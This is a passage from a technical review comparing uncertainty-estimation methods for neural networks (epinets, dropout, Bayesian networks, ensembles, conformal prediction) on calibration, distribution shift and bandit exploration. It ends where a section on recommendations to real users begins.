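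*Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Scientific Discovery* (2025) found the opposite error when it compared Bayesian physics-informed networks with deep ensembles and its own method. The Bayesian bands tended to be too wide and the ensemble bands much too narrow. (The paper also calls its method E-PINN, but the "E" stands for "evidential" and the method does not use an epinet.) The two studies used different problems, so both may be right. Together they suggest that Bayesian bands in physics-informed networks are not consistently too narrow, and that their width depends on the researchers' choice of prior, noise level and sampler.

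### An advantage for the epinet

A band can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because it is centred in the wrong place. The epinet in these tests started from a base network that Nair and colleagues had trained without noise. If that network's predictions were close to the true solution, even a fairly narrow band around them would contain it.

Suppose one method's prediction is off by 0.05 and another's by 0.25, and both have bands that extend 0.2 on either side. The first band contains the truth and the second does not, although both methods represent the same amount of uncertainty. A fair comparison would give all three methods the same noisy measurements from the start, or report how far each method's central prediction was from the truth.

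Nair and colleagues also tested variations on their own method, including whether to train the epinet together with the base network or to freeze the base network first. On the same data, the average width of the bands was 0.21 with joint training and 0.26 with a frozen base, which is about a quarter wider. A correct posterior depends on the data, the prior and the noise, not on training order. This difference is small next to the fivefold difference between dropout and the epinet in regression, but it means the width of an epinet's bands partly reflects how it was trained.

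### What the epinet's bands measure

Nair and colleagues' algorithm computes the band only from the spread of outputs across index values. The E-PINN can also represent noise, as variation in the output at a fixed index value, but the band excludes this variation. That is sensible for these tests, because the researchers checked the bands against the true solution rather than new noisy measurements.

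During training, the algorithm draws fresh noise independently of the index, so the noise averages out and the spread can become too small.

In the one-weight example, the nominal 95% band of an epinet without tied noise would contain the true weight only 47% of the time after nine measurements and 16% of the time after 99.

The measured coverage of 0.91 to 1.00 is very different from this, so something else must have kept the bands wide. The most likely source is the fixed prior network. The learnable part may not have fully cancelled the prior network's variation, either because the learnable part is small or because training stopped too early. The prior network's scale would then largely determine the width of the bands. If so, the high coverage shows that the scale was large enough for these problems, but not that it would be right for a problem with ten times as much data or noise.

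One could test the bands by varying the amount of data and the noise separately. A correct band narrows with more measurements and widens with more noise. If an epinet's bands stayed wide as measurements accumulated, their width would reflect the designer's choice of prior network more than a lack of data.

### Dropout bands in engineering

More researchers have measured the coverage of dropout, and their results range from far too low to 100%. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared dropout with a deep ensemble on simulated crashes of a steel bumper beam into a barrier. Chavare ran 90 conventional simulations with different thicknesses of steel, each of which took about 15 minutes on a desktop computer, then trained networks to imitate 85 of them and kept five for testing. The networks predicted how far one point on the front of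 the beam moved over 101 time steps. The point's maximum displacement was typically about 180 mm.

With 50 runs per prediction, the dropout network's nominal 95% bands contained the simulated movement at every time step of all five tests. The bands were 12.6 to 15.3 mm wide on average. The network used concrete dropout, which learns its dropout rates during training. All 25 rates started at 0.10 and ended between 0.08 and 0.14. Chavare reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and argues against choosing deep ensembles by default. The ensemble's ten networks took about ten hours to train, while the dropout network took 2.6 hours on a slower processor.

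Coverage of 100% on 505 time steps is weaker evidence than the number of steps suggests, because they come from only five crashes and the steps within each crash are closely related. If we count each crash as one observation, a band with exactly 95% coverage would contain all five about 77% of the time. The result therefore shows that the bands were not badly overconfident, but it can't show whether they were too wide.

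The correlation between error and average band width across the five tests was only 0.03, which doesn't support Chavare's suggestion that the bands were wider where the network was less accurate. The least accurate test had the widest band, at 15.3 mm, but the most accurate test had a band of 14.3 mm, wider than those of two less accurate ones. Five tests are too few to rule out a relationship.

When the dropout rates are learned, someone must still choose the weight of the loss term that pushes them towards one half, although Chavare describes the resulting estimates as free of such settings. Chavare used a weight of 0.001. A larger weight would push the rates up and normally widen the bands.

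In *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tested dropout in neural operators. These networks take a whole field as input, such as the permeability of the ground at every point, and predict another, such as the pressure of water flowing through it. On 100 test cases of this flow problem, dropout with 20 runs had a coverage of 0.990 and a deep ensemble had 0.998. A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior around the trained weights, had much narrower bands and a coverage of 0.869.

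Dropout did worse on air flow around cars. The 100 test cars had shapes that the network had not seen in training, and coverage fell to 0.776, counting a point as covered only if the bands for both pressure and velocity contained the true values. Most of the misses were in the pressure. Song and colleagues proposed applying random variation only to the network's first stage, which turns the input into internal features, and leaving the rest fixed. Here are the two methods' results for pressure:

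| Method | Coverage | Average half-width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout the network | 0.787 | 71.2 |
| Random variation in the first stage only | 0.961 | 68.2 |

The second method's bands were slightly narrower but contained the truth far more often, so the width of the dropout bands was not the main problem. Song and colleagues attribute dropout's failure partly to its average predictions, which can shift away from the truth when switching off units throughout the network removes features it needs. They also found that dropout widened the bands fairly evenly around the car instead of mostly where the errors were.

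Running dropout more times does not fix this. Song and colleagues increased the number of runs from 5 to 10,000. The uncertainty maps became smoother at first, but the predictions, bands and coverage were almost the same at 10,000 runs as at 1,000. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the spread that dropout produces. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the typical error in their estimated standard deviation falls from about 16% with 20 runs to about 0.7% with 10,000. But the spread itself can be wrong, as the one-weight example showed.

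In *Toward Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a study of turbulence, dropout was underconfident and deep ensembles were overconfident in some regions, although the ensembles made the most accurate predictions. Together, these studies do not support a general rule that dropout's bands are too narrow or too wide.

### Setting the width from held-out errors

If a band contains the truth too rarely, the obvious remedy is to widen it. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the band understates them by the same factor everywhere. A nominal 95% band with coverage of 0.84 then needs to be about 1.4 times as wide, and one with coverage of 0.54 about 2.7 times as wide. Conformal prediction finds such a factor from data, without assuming a normal distribution. It works with any method that gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$:

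1. Set aside $n$ examples that the network never trains on.
2. For each of them, divide the size of the error by the stated uncertainty:

$$s_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)}$$

3. Sort these scores. For a band that should miss a share $\alpha$ of new values, let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
4. For a new input, use the band from $\mu(x)-q\,\sigma(x)$ to $\mu(x)+q\,\sigma(x)$.

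Suppose we want an 80% band and have nine held-out examples with scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.2 and 5.0. Then $k$ is 8 and $q$ is 3.2. Under a normal distribution, $q$ would have been 1.28, so the original bands were too narrow, and the new ones are 2.5 times as wide.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new example is of the same kind as the nine held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when we sort all ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than $q$. This holds even if $\sigma(x)$ is a poor measure of uncertainty.

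The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but measurements aren't if the conditions change between the held-out examples and the new ones.

Nava, Johny and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization*, applied conformal prediction to dropout. Instead of multiplying the spread by a factor, they started with the range between two percentiles of the dropout outputs and moved the percentiles until the range contained the right share of the held-out values. They used five public datasets and a target of 80%. In each of 20 trials, they trained on 562 examples, set the width with 188 and tested on 250. They also tried standard conformal prediction, which gives every input a band of the same width. The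 average coverage was:

| Dataset | Dropout alone | Standard conformal prediction | Conformal prediction with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Kernel | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Superconductivity | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Popularity | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Dropout alone fell well short of the target coverage on every dataset, and adding conformal prediction brought it to within three percentage points. Coverage still varied between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 0.04 with 188 examples to set the width of the bands and 250 to test it. The guarantee therefore applies to average coverage over many such trials, and a user who sets the width once may get 76% or 84%.

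The low figures for dropout alone don't show that it misjudges epistemic uncertainty. Nava and colleagues compared the bands with measurements, which include noise, but they don't mention a noise term in the dropout bands. Even a perfect epistemic band would fail this test. In the one-weight example after nine measurements, the exact 80% band for the weight would contain only about 30% of new measurements. The study shows that users should not treat the raw spread of dropout as a prediction interval.

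Yu and colleagues brought conformal prediction to physics-informed networks. They started from five measures of uncertainty, including dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and tested them on four equations. They report that the adjusted bands were reliably calibrated and did better than the unadjusted ones. Two of their five measures need no random outputs at all. The simpler one is based on the distance from the new input to its $K$ nearest training points:

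$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|x-x_k\|^2$$

If even this formula can give bands with the right average coverage, correct coverage after the adjustment is no evidence that a method represents its uncertainty well. The methods still differ in how wide their adjusted bands are and in whether the bands are widest where the errors are largest. Yu and colleagues also developed a local version that uses different factors for different regions. In their tests, it gave narrower bands than the standard version and identified the regions with more uncertainty.

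An epinet's spread could serve as $\sigma(x)$ without any change to the method, but none of these studies tried it. This would be a fairer comparison than raw coverage because it would remove differences that come only from an arbitrary scale, such as the size of the prior network or the dropout rate. If the epinet's adjusted bands were narrower than those of dropout and a Bayesian network at the same coverage, its spread would track the errors more closely than theirs.

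Conformal prediction also reduces the number of examples available for training, which is a drawback when data are scarce. For a 95% band, the rule in step 3 needs at least 19 held-out examples, because with fewer, the score it requires would lie beyond the largest one. Nair and colleagues' regression problem had only 32 measurements, so holding out 19 would leave 13 for training.

That regression problem also breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, because nobody measured the curve near the ends of the range. Held-out measurements could come only from the middle, so they couldn't be used to estimate errors near the ends. If the original bands were too wide in the middle, the held-out scores would be small, and conformal prediction would narrow the bands everywhere, which could make them worse at the ends. Song and colleagues give a similar warning about their own bands, whose scale they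 also set with held-out data. They suggest checking for unfamiliar inputs, recalibrating regularly, or falling back on a more cautious rule when the inputs have changed.

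## What happens on inputs unlike the training data?

Held-out examples can correct the width of an uncertainty band only for similar inputs. After a distribution shift, users have to rely on the spread of a method's own predictions, which should grow wherever the training data no longer support a prediction. None of the methods does this reliably in published tests. Epinets assign almost as much confidence to predictions about unknown objects as to those about familiar ones. Dropout and mean-field inference underestimate uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. Accurately sampled Bayesian networks do show uncertainty there, but they can misclassify many more corrupted images than an ordinary network.

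Unfamiliar inputs don't always call for more doubt, so distance from the training data isn't enough to tell whether a prediction is reliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that has one input number and two classes. If the training examples all lie near the boundary between the classes, the classifier also does well far away from them. If they lie only at the two extremes, the position of the boundary is a guess, and predictions in the middle are unreliable.

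### Epinets on misleading, unknown and corrupted images

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, by members of the DeepMind team that developed the epinet, tested the ImageNet epinets without any further training. It compared ResNets of four sizes, the same ResNets with epinets, and ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s on three collections of images:

- ImageNet-A contains photographs of known classes that researchers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.
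- ImageNet-O contains photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 training classes.
- ImageNet-C contains ordinary test photographs with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity.

On the two collections with known labels, adding an epinet to a ResNet had these effects:

| Measure | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About the same | About the same |
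| Calibration error | Better | Slightly better |
| Marginal log loss | Slightly better | No better |
| Joint log loss | Much better | Much better |

On ImageNet-A, the epinet's accuracy was below 10%. The models' average confidence ranged from 34% to 42%, which the paper describes as reasonable. It also reports that fewer than 5% of the images led any model to a wrong answer with more than 95% certainty. But an accuracy below 10% and an average confidence of at least 34% imply a calibration error of at least 0.24, so the epinet was still badly overconfident.

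A model can greatly lower its joint log loss without changing its marginal predictions, so the large improvement in joint log loss doesn't mean that users get a better warning about a single photograph.

ImageNet-O has no correct labels, so the researchers tested whether the models could pick out its images from a mixture with ordinary ones. They ranked the images by the probability of the top label, treating low probabilities as a sign of unknown objects. The epinets did better than the ResNets, which did better than the ensembles, but even the epinets were not much better than a random ranking. On average, the ResNets and ensembles were more confident about the unknown objects than about the familiar ones. Larger ResNets, with or without epinets, were less confident about unknown objects than smaller ResNets were.

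This ranking used the averaged probabilities, not the disagreement between index values, and averaging can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose a base network scores one of two labels 4 points above the other, which gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 98%. If an epinet adds Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of 1 to that difference, the averaged probability is still about 97%. Even a standard deviation of 4 lowers it only to about 82%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the epinet's disagreement would have been a better signal.

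The paper concludes that epinets may be useful but are "far from the complete solution". This version was not designed for distribution shift, and the paper suggests that epinets need a stronger prior to represent the possibility of unfamiliar inputs. Data augmentation, applied to either the images or the features, could supply that prior.

### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

A likely cause of the overconfidence is that the base network computes much the same features for some unknown objects as for familiar ones, so the epinet's learnable part cannot tell them apart. The ImageNet study did not test this hypothesis.

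The problem, known as feature collapse, also affects other methods that work on a network's features. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied Gaussian processes that take such features as input. These models become more uncertain with distance from the training examples, but the distance is between features, not images. In a two-dimensional example, an ordinary network squeezed the whole plane onto a line and mapped a point from an empty region onto one of the classes. The team also proved that the usual training objective for these models encourages collapse.

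Their remedy is to make the network approximately preserve distances:

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\|x-x'\|,\qquad L_1>0$$

The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper limit prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. To approximate these limits, the network has connections that carry each layer's input past the layer, and a cap on how much each layer can magnify its input.

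Researchers trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they were more uncertain about photographs of house numbers. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model scored 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it, and another improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The model that scored 0.498 classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, so high accuracy does not rule out collapse. But the constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, which may account for part of the improvement.

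Even when a model keeps features apart, its uncertainty can shrink on unfamiliar inputs. van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested an approximate Gaussian process that is linear in a fixed set of features. In regions without data, its uncertainty band was wide after training on 1,000 points but narrow after training on a million points drawn from the same places as the first 1,000. A linear epinet should have the same fault. If the training features cover every direction, more data will shrink its spread for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

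A prior network that receives the raw image can restore some of the missing doubt. Suppose two images have the same features, but only one resembles the training data. These are illustrative outputs for an index of one number:

| Image | Learnable part | Prior network on pixels | Sum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | $-1.8z$ | $2z$ | $0.2z$ | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar, very different prior output | $-1.8z$ | $-z$ | $-2.8z$ | 2.8 |
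| Unfamiliar, similar prior output | $-1.8z$ | $1.9z$ | $0.1z$ | 0.1 |

For the familiar image, the learnable part adds a term that cancels most of the prior network's output. It adds the same term for both unfamiliar images, so the spread grows only if the random pixel network happens to give an unfamiliar image a clearly different output from the familiar one. The ImageNet epinet had a prior network of this kind and still did poorly on ImageNet-O. Its pixel networks may have varied too little between images, or averaging the probabilities may have hidden the variation.

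Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, ran an outside test of an epinet without this safeguard, in which both the learnable part and the prior network received only the features of the last layer. Ray trained on CIFAR-10 and, for dropout and the epinet, measured disagreement by the mutual information between the label and the random choice:

$$I=H\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\Bigr)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

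where $H$ is entropy and $M$ was 20. This is zero when all the samples agree, even if they all give each label the same probability. The table shows the AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50 new classes | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.1% | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 93.0% | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
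| Epinet | 89.0% | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 95.3% | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |

On average, the epinet scored slightly higher than the ordinary network and dropout but lower than the ensemble. It was worse than the ordinary network at detecting random noise. However, Ray trained each model only once, except for the five members of the ensemble, and the models' accuracies differ by up to eight percentage points. When Ray trained a different detector five times, its average score had a standard deviation of 0.0085, about the same as the gap between the average scores of the epinet and the ordinary network.

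Feature collapse can't explain all of these results. Ray also used the ordinary network to measure how far each image's last-layer features were from those of the nearest training images. This distance scored 0.991 on random noise, so the noise images had distinctive features in that network. If the epinet's base network was similar, its features contained the information needed to distinguish the noise, but the epinet's spread did not reflect it. The same distance scored only 0.850 on house numbers, which fits the collapse explanation better.

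Features from an earlier layer seem to help. Ray's detector combined them with last-layer features, and removing them lowered its average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.927 and its score on house numbers from 0.916 to 0.899. The detector's best version averaged 0.948, but its final training stage included other house numbers and noise images, which the methods in the table did not use. An epinet could also receive features from several layers, though Ray did not try this.

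### Weights that the data never constrain

Bayesian networks can have the opposite problem, with unfamiliar inputs changing their predictions too much. The sampled network that beat an ensemble of 50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs was only 44% accurate on heavily pixelated ones. A single network with ordinary training was 69% accurate on the pixelated photographs, even though it was over five percentage points less accurate than the sampled network on clean ones.

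Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this to weights about which the training data contain no information. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. The network multiplies the weight on such a pixel by zero, so the weight has no effect on the likelihood and its posterior is the same as its prior. If noise later brightens the corner, each sampled network multiplies the new value by a weight drawn from the prior.

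In the two-weight example, this does no harm to the average prediction. At the unfamiliar input (1, −1), the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1.41, but its mean is still zero because positive and negative weights cancel. In a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, they no longer cancel. If $w$ has a standard Gaussian distribution and the pixel has the value $x$, then

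$$\mathbb E[\max(0,wx)]=\frac{|x|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.40\,|x|$$

The unit's average output therefore rises as the corner pixel brightens, although the training data never linked that pixel to any label. Ordinary training with weight decay instead drives that pixel's weight to zero, so the pixel has no effect.

The same argument applies to any combination of pixels that never changes in the training data. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST digits. The Bayesian and ordinary networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. Noise along the 50 directions in which they varied least barely affected the ordinary network, but the Bayesian network lost much of its accuracy. On digits with added fog or brightness, one Bayesian network was no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above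 90% accuracy.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average networks in which weight decay has already shrunk the weights that the training data don't constrain. Dropout also stays close to ordinary training. An epinet added to a frozen base network leaves that network's weights unchanged, which is consistent with its accuracy on ImageNet-C being nearly the same as the base network's. If the epinet's prior network receives raw pixels, it could still respond to a bright corner of an image, but mainly by widening the spread of the predictions.

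The failure depends on the prior as well as on Bayes' rule, because a standard Gaussian prior gives a corner pixel as much potential influence as one in the middle. The 2021 paper therefore proposed a different prior for the first layer's weights:

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha S+\varepsilon I)$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\varepsilon$ is small. This keeps weights near zero in directions where the inputs never vary. It made the Bayesian networks much more robust to noise, and in several tests they became competitive with ensembles. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast, however, the Bayesian network was still less accurate than an ordinary one.

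This repair gains accuracy by assuming that whatever never varied in training doesn't matter. In the two-weight example, a prior variance of 0.01 along the unseen direction would reduce the standard deviation at (1, −1) from 1.41 to 0.14. The assumption is sensible for a corner pixel, but it could be dangerous for a medical measurement that happened to be constant among the training patients.

In a standard Bayesian network, a new input leaves the posterior over weights unchanged but can still affect the predictive uncertainty. In the two-weight example, the spread rises from 0.32 to 1.41 under one fixed posterior. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) go too far in concluding that the new input has no effect on this uncertainty, but they propose a prior that changes with the input and makes a stronger adjustment. With two classes, this prior scores each setting of the weights by $\ln p+\ln(1-p)$ at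 the new input and at the training inputs, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The score is −1.39 for $p=0.5$ and −3.93 for $p=0.98$, so the prior favours weights that give $p$ near 0.5 at the new input unless the training labels require otherwise.

In a synthetic test where the training data left out the middle of the range, this method had the lowest calibration error and was correctly less certain in the middle than at the edges. It was also more accurate than three distance-based methods in six tests on shifted images. But Slavutsky and Blei did not compare it with epinets, dropout or a sampled Bayesian network. Their main results on real data are about accuracy and prediction error, not uncertainty.

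### Gaps between clusters of data

Dropout and mean-field inference have trouble with inputs that lie between two groups of training examples. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If dropout leaves the inputs alone and acts only on the hidden units, the variance of the output is

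$$\operatorname{var}f(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\max\bigl(0,a_i(x)\bigr)^2$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of the $i$-th output weight and $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each term is flat and then curves upwards, so the sum can't have a hump. The variance anywhere between two points is therefore at most the larger of the variances at those points.

For example, suppose a model has two units, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and each output weight has a variance of 0.1. The standard deviation of its prediction is 0.32 at both −1 and 1, but zero at 0. If the training data lie at −1 and 1, the model is most confident at 0, where it has no data.

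The limit for mean-field inference is slightly looser. On a line segment through the origin, the variance at a point closer to the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If the ends have equal variances, the band at that point can be at most 1.41 times as wide as at the ends. Neither limit comes from Bayesian inference itself, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kind of network gave a much wider band in the gap, almost identical to a Gaussian process's.

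Deeper networks could in principle avoid the problem, since Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers both methods can approximate any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely. In practice, training did not find such solutions. The deeper networks' uncertainty bands were often about ten times too narrow between two clusters of data and somewhat too wide at the clusters. Even when the researchers started from weights with the right uncertainty between the clusters, further training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

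This can lead to poor choices about which data to collect. Foong and colleagues started with five measurements from a dataset on ship engines and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the most uncertain prediction. For networks with one hidden layer, and for the matching Gaussian process, the final errors were:

| Method | Most uncertain measurements | Random measurements |
|---|---|---|
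| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

A model that always predicts the average would have an error of about 1. Mean-field inference never selected measurements from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, choosing measurements by uncertainty worked about as well as choosing them at random for both approximations, while the Gaussian process still reduced its error by about two thirds.

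In 2025, Djupskås and colleagues confirmed the problem for dropout networks with two hidden layers. Besides the curves with a gap, they fitted a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the middle of the training data. A Gaussian process trained on 500 points was much less certain in the hole than elsewhere, but a dropout network trained on 10,000 points had the same variance everywhere, despite large errors in the hole. They also combined networks with different starting weights. The extra uncertainty in the gap came from this ensemble rather than from dropout, since the uncertainty band looked more like a Bayesian one with dropout off than with it on.

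Neither study tested an epinet. The theorem about dropout does not apply to epinets, because a prior network can vary more inside a gap in the training data than at the gap's edges. That variation may not remain after training, because the learnable part learns to cancel it at the training data and may also cancel it inside the gap.

### Calibration as corruption grows

For classifiers, the broadest comparison is by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, who applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Accuracy and calibration both worsened with greater shift for every method. The table gives the calibration error across the corrupted test sets, as the median and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded:

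| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Ordinary network with tuned temperature | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout throughout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | Not tested | Not tested |
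| Mean-field inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout applied throughout the network did about as well as the ensemble on typical corruptions of CIFAR-10, but it fell behind on the worst ones. The ranking of the methods depends on the data. Mean-field inference was the most robust on handwritten digits but hard to train on larger problems, and dropout overtook the ensemble on heavily altered ad-click data.

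The results for last-layer methods are the most relevant to epinets, which also leave most of the network fixed and add variation near the end. On CIFAR-10, last-layer methods were no better calibrated than the ordinary network. On news articles, last-layer dropout gave less uncertain predictions than full dropout for unfamiliar topics, although the two were similar for familiar ones. This is consistent with the fixed layers discarding information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. An epinet also has a prior network, so it may perform differently.

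Tuning a temperature on ordinary data does not reliably fix a model's confidence on unusual inputs. Ovadia and colleagues found that it gave good calibration on ordinary test images but lost much of its benefit as the shift grew, and on the advertising data it made predictions worse than no adjustment. In the DeepMind study, temperatures tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs worsened the results of every model on ImageNet-A, and of the ResNets and epinets on ImageNet-C.

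The two studies have conflicting results for ensembles. In the DeepMind study, larger ensembles had worse calibration error on ImageNet-C. Those with more than three members did better with a temperature below 1, which makes predictions more extreme, so they were probably underconfident. Averaging several networks makes predictions less extreme, which improves calibration if the individual networks are overconfident but worsens it otherwise. An ensemble's advantage under shift may therefore depend on how its members were trained.

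*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a review from July 2026, still ranks deep ensembles above Bayesian networks. It explains that variational methods usually settle around one solution and miss others that fit the data equally well. But its evidence for the ranking is from 2019 and 2020 and includes the study by Ovadia and colleagues, so the review isn't independent confirmation. Its explanation also doesn't cover accurately sampled networks, which do poorly on corrupted images because of unconstrained weights.

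### Tests that would separate the methods

A single average over many kinds of shift would hide these differences. A better comparison would give every method the same architecture and training data, repeat the training several times, and test each suspected weakness separately. The existing results suggest what to expect:

| Test | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Remove the middle of the training range | Dropout and mean-field inference express too little doubt there; a sampled Bayesian network expresses more |
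| Change pixels that were constant in training but don't affect the label | A sampled Bayesian network with a standard Gaussian prior loses accuracy; ensembles and epinets lose little |
| Show unknown objects whose last-layer features match those of familiar ones | An epinet that receives only features expresses no extra doubt; one with a prior network on pixels may do so |

The third test is the most useful for epinets. Researchers could search a large image collection for pairs, one familiar and one unknown, that get nearly identical features from the base network. They could then compare three epinets: one that receives only last-layer features, one that also receives features from earlier layers, and one whose prior network receives the image. If the last two gave the unknown images a clearly wider spread, feature collapse would be a large part of the problem, and these designs would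 partly fix it. If all three failed, the prior network would need to change.

Each test should evaluate both the averaged probabilities and the disagreement between samples, since an epinet could do badly on one and well on the other. Tests should also include harmless changes, such as a brighter background that leaves a digit easy to read. A method that gives high uncertainty for every changed input would detect all the unknown objects, but it would also raise so many false alarms that users would soon ignore them.

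## Does an epinet lead to better decisions, and at what cost?

The epinet's developers argue that a model that represents its own uncertainty should choose better what to try next. In their simulated tests, agents with epinets did choose better, and they used far less computation than large ensembles. There is less evidence from real users and language models. The most striking recent result, a tenfold reduction in the feedback needed for a language model, comes from a related design that is not an epinet, and only part of that reduction is due to modeling uncertainty.

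### Thompson sampling

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards it does not fully know. If it always takes the option with the best average prediction, it may never try a better one. Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933, avoids this by choosing each option with the probability that it is the best. With an epinet, the agent can follow the rule without calculating those probabilities:

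1. Draw one index value $z$.
2. Predict the reward of every option with that $z$, and take the option with the highest prediction, as if that version of the model were true.
3. Observe the reward and add it to the data.
4. Train the network a little further and start again with a new $z$.

Suppose option A reliably gives a reward of 0.5, and the network predicts $0.4+0.2z$ for option B. B looks better whenever $z$ is above 0.5, so the agent tries it about 31% of the time. If B gives low rewards, training lowers the prediction for B and narrows its spread, so the agent gradually stops trying it.

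The rule works only if the spread reflects doubts that more data would settle. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* illustrates this with a set of options that each pay 1 or 0 like a fair coin, plus one that either always pays 1 or always pays 0. Every option has the same marginal prediction, 0.5. An agent with the right joint predictions tries the unusual option in about half of the rounds, and a single try settles the matter. Its expected regret, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best option, is 0.5. An agent that uses only marginal predictions has to find the unusual option by chance. With 1,000 options, its expected regret is 250. (These totals are calculations for the example. The paper gives only how regret grows with the number of options.)

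When rewards depend on a series of actions, the agent should keep the same $z$ throughout. Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems*, describe a user who gives positive feedback only after a run of recommendations that all come from the right one of two genres. For a run of ten, an agent that chooses the genre independently each time succeeds in one visit out of 1,024, while an agent that commits to one sampled model for the visit succeeds in half of them.

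### Simulated decisions

The main test of epinets in decision-making is a neural bandit, a problem in which a random neural network determines each option's reward. The DeepMind team gave its agents 1,000 options, each described by 100 random numbers. At each of 50,000 steps, an agent chose an option, received a reward of 0 or 1, and updated its network. The team compared an ordinary network, dropout, a deep ensemble, a hypermodel, an ensemble with prior functions and an epinet, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

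The epinet had the lowest total regret and the lowest average regret at every stage. It also needed orders of magnitude less computation than the large ensembles.

Performance in the bandit correlated with the quality of joint predictions on the Neural Testbed (0.73, interval 0.65 to 0.81). Its correlation with the quality of marginal predictions was −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21). This supports the developers' preference for joint scores, but the data come from repeated runs of only six methods. Three of the six have prior functions, which could improve both joint scores and exploration. The result therefore does not show that a better joint score would improve decisions for any given method.

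Like the Neural Testbed, the bandit suits the epinet unusually well, because its rewards come from the same kind of random network as the epinet's priors. A second set of tests avoids this advantage by using bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement learning problems that test separate abilities, such as exploration and coping with noise. Here the epinet performed about as well as large ensembles, again with orders of magnitude less computation. On the hardest exploration problems, only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions succeeded consistently. Dropout and the plain ensemble behaved much like the ordinary network.

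These results suggest that the exploration works because of the prior functions, and that the epinet's contribution is to reduce the computation they need. However, the epinet was somewhat less robust than other methods when the size of the rewards changed. The team had already tried to prevent this by taking 100 random actions in each problem and using the results to rescale the prior networks.

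### Recommendations to real users

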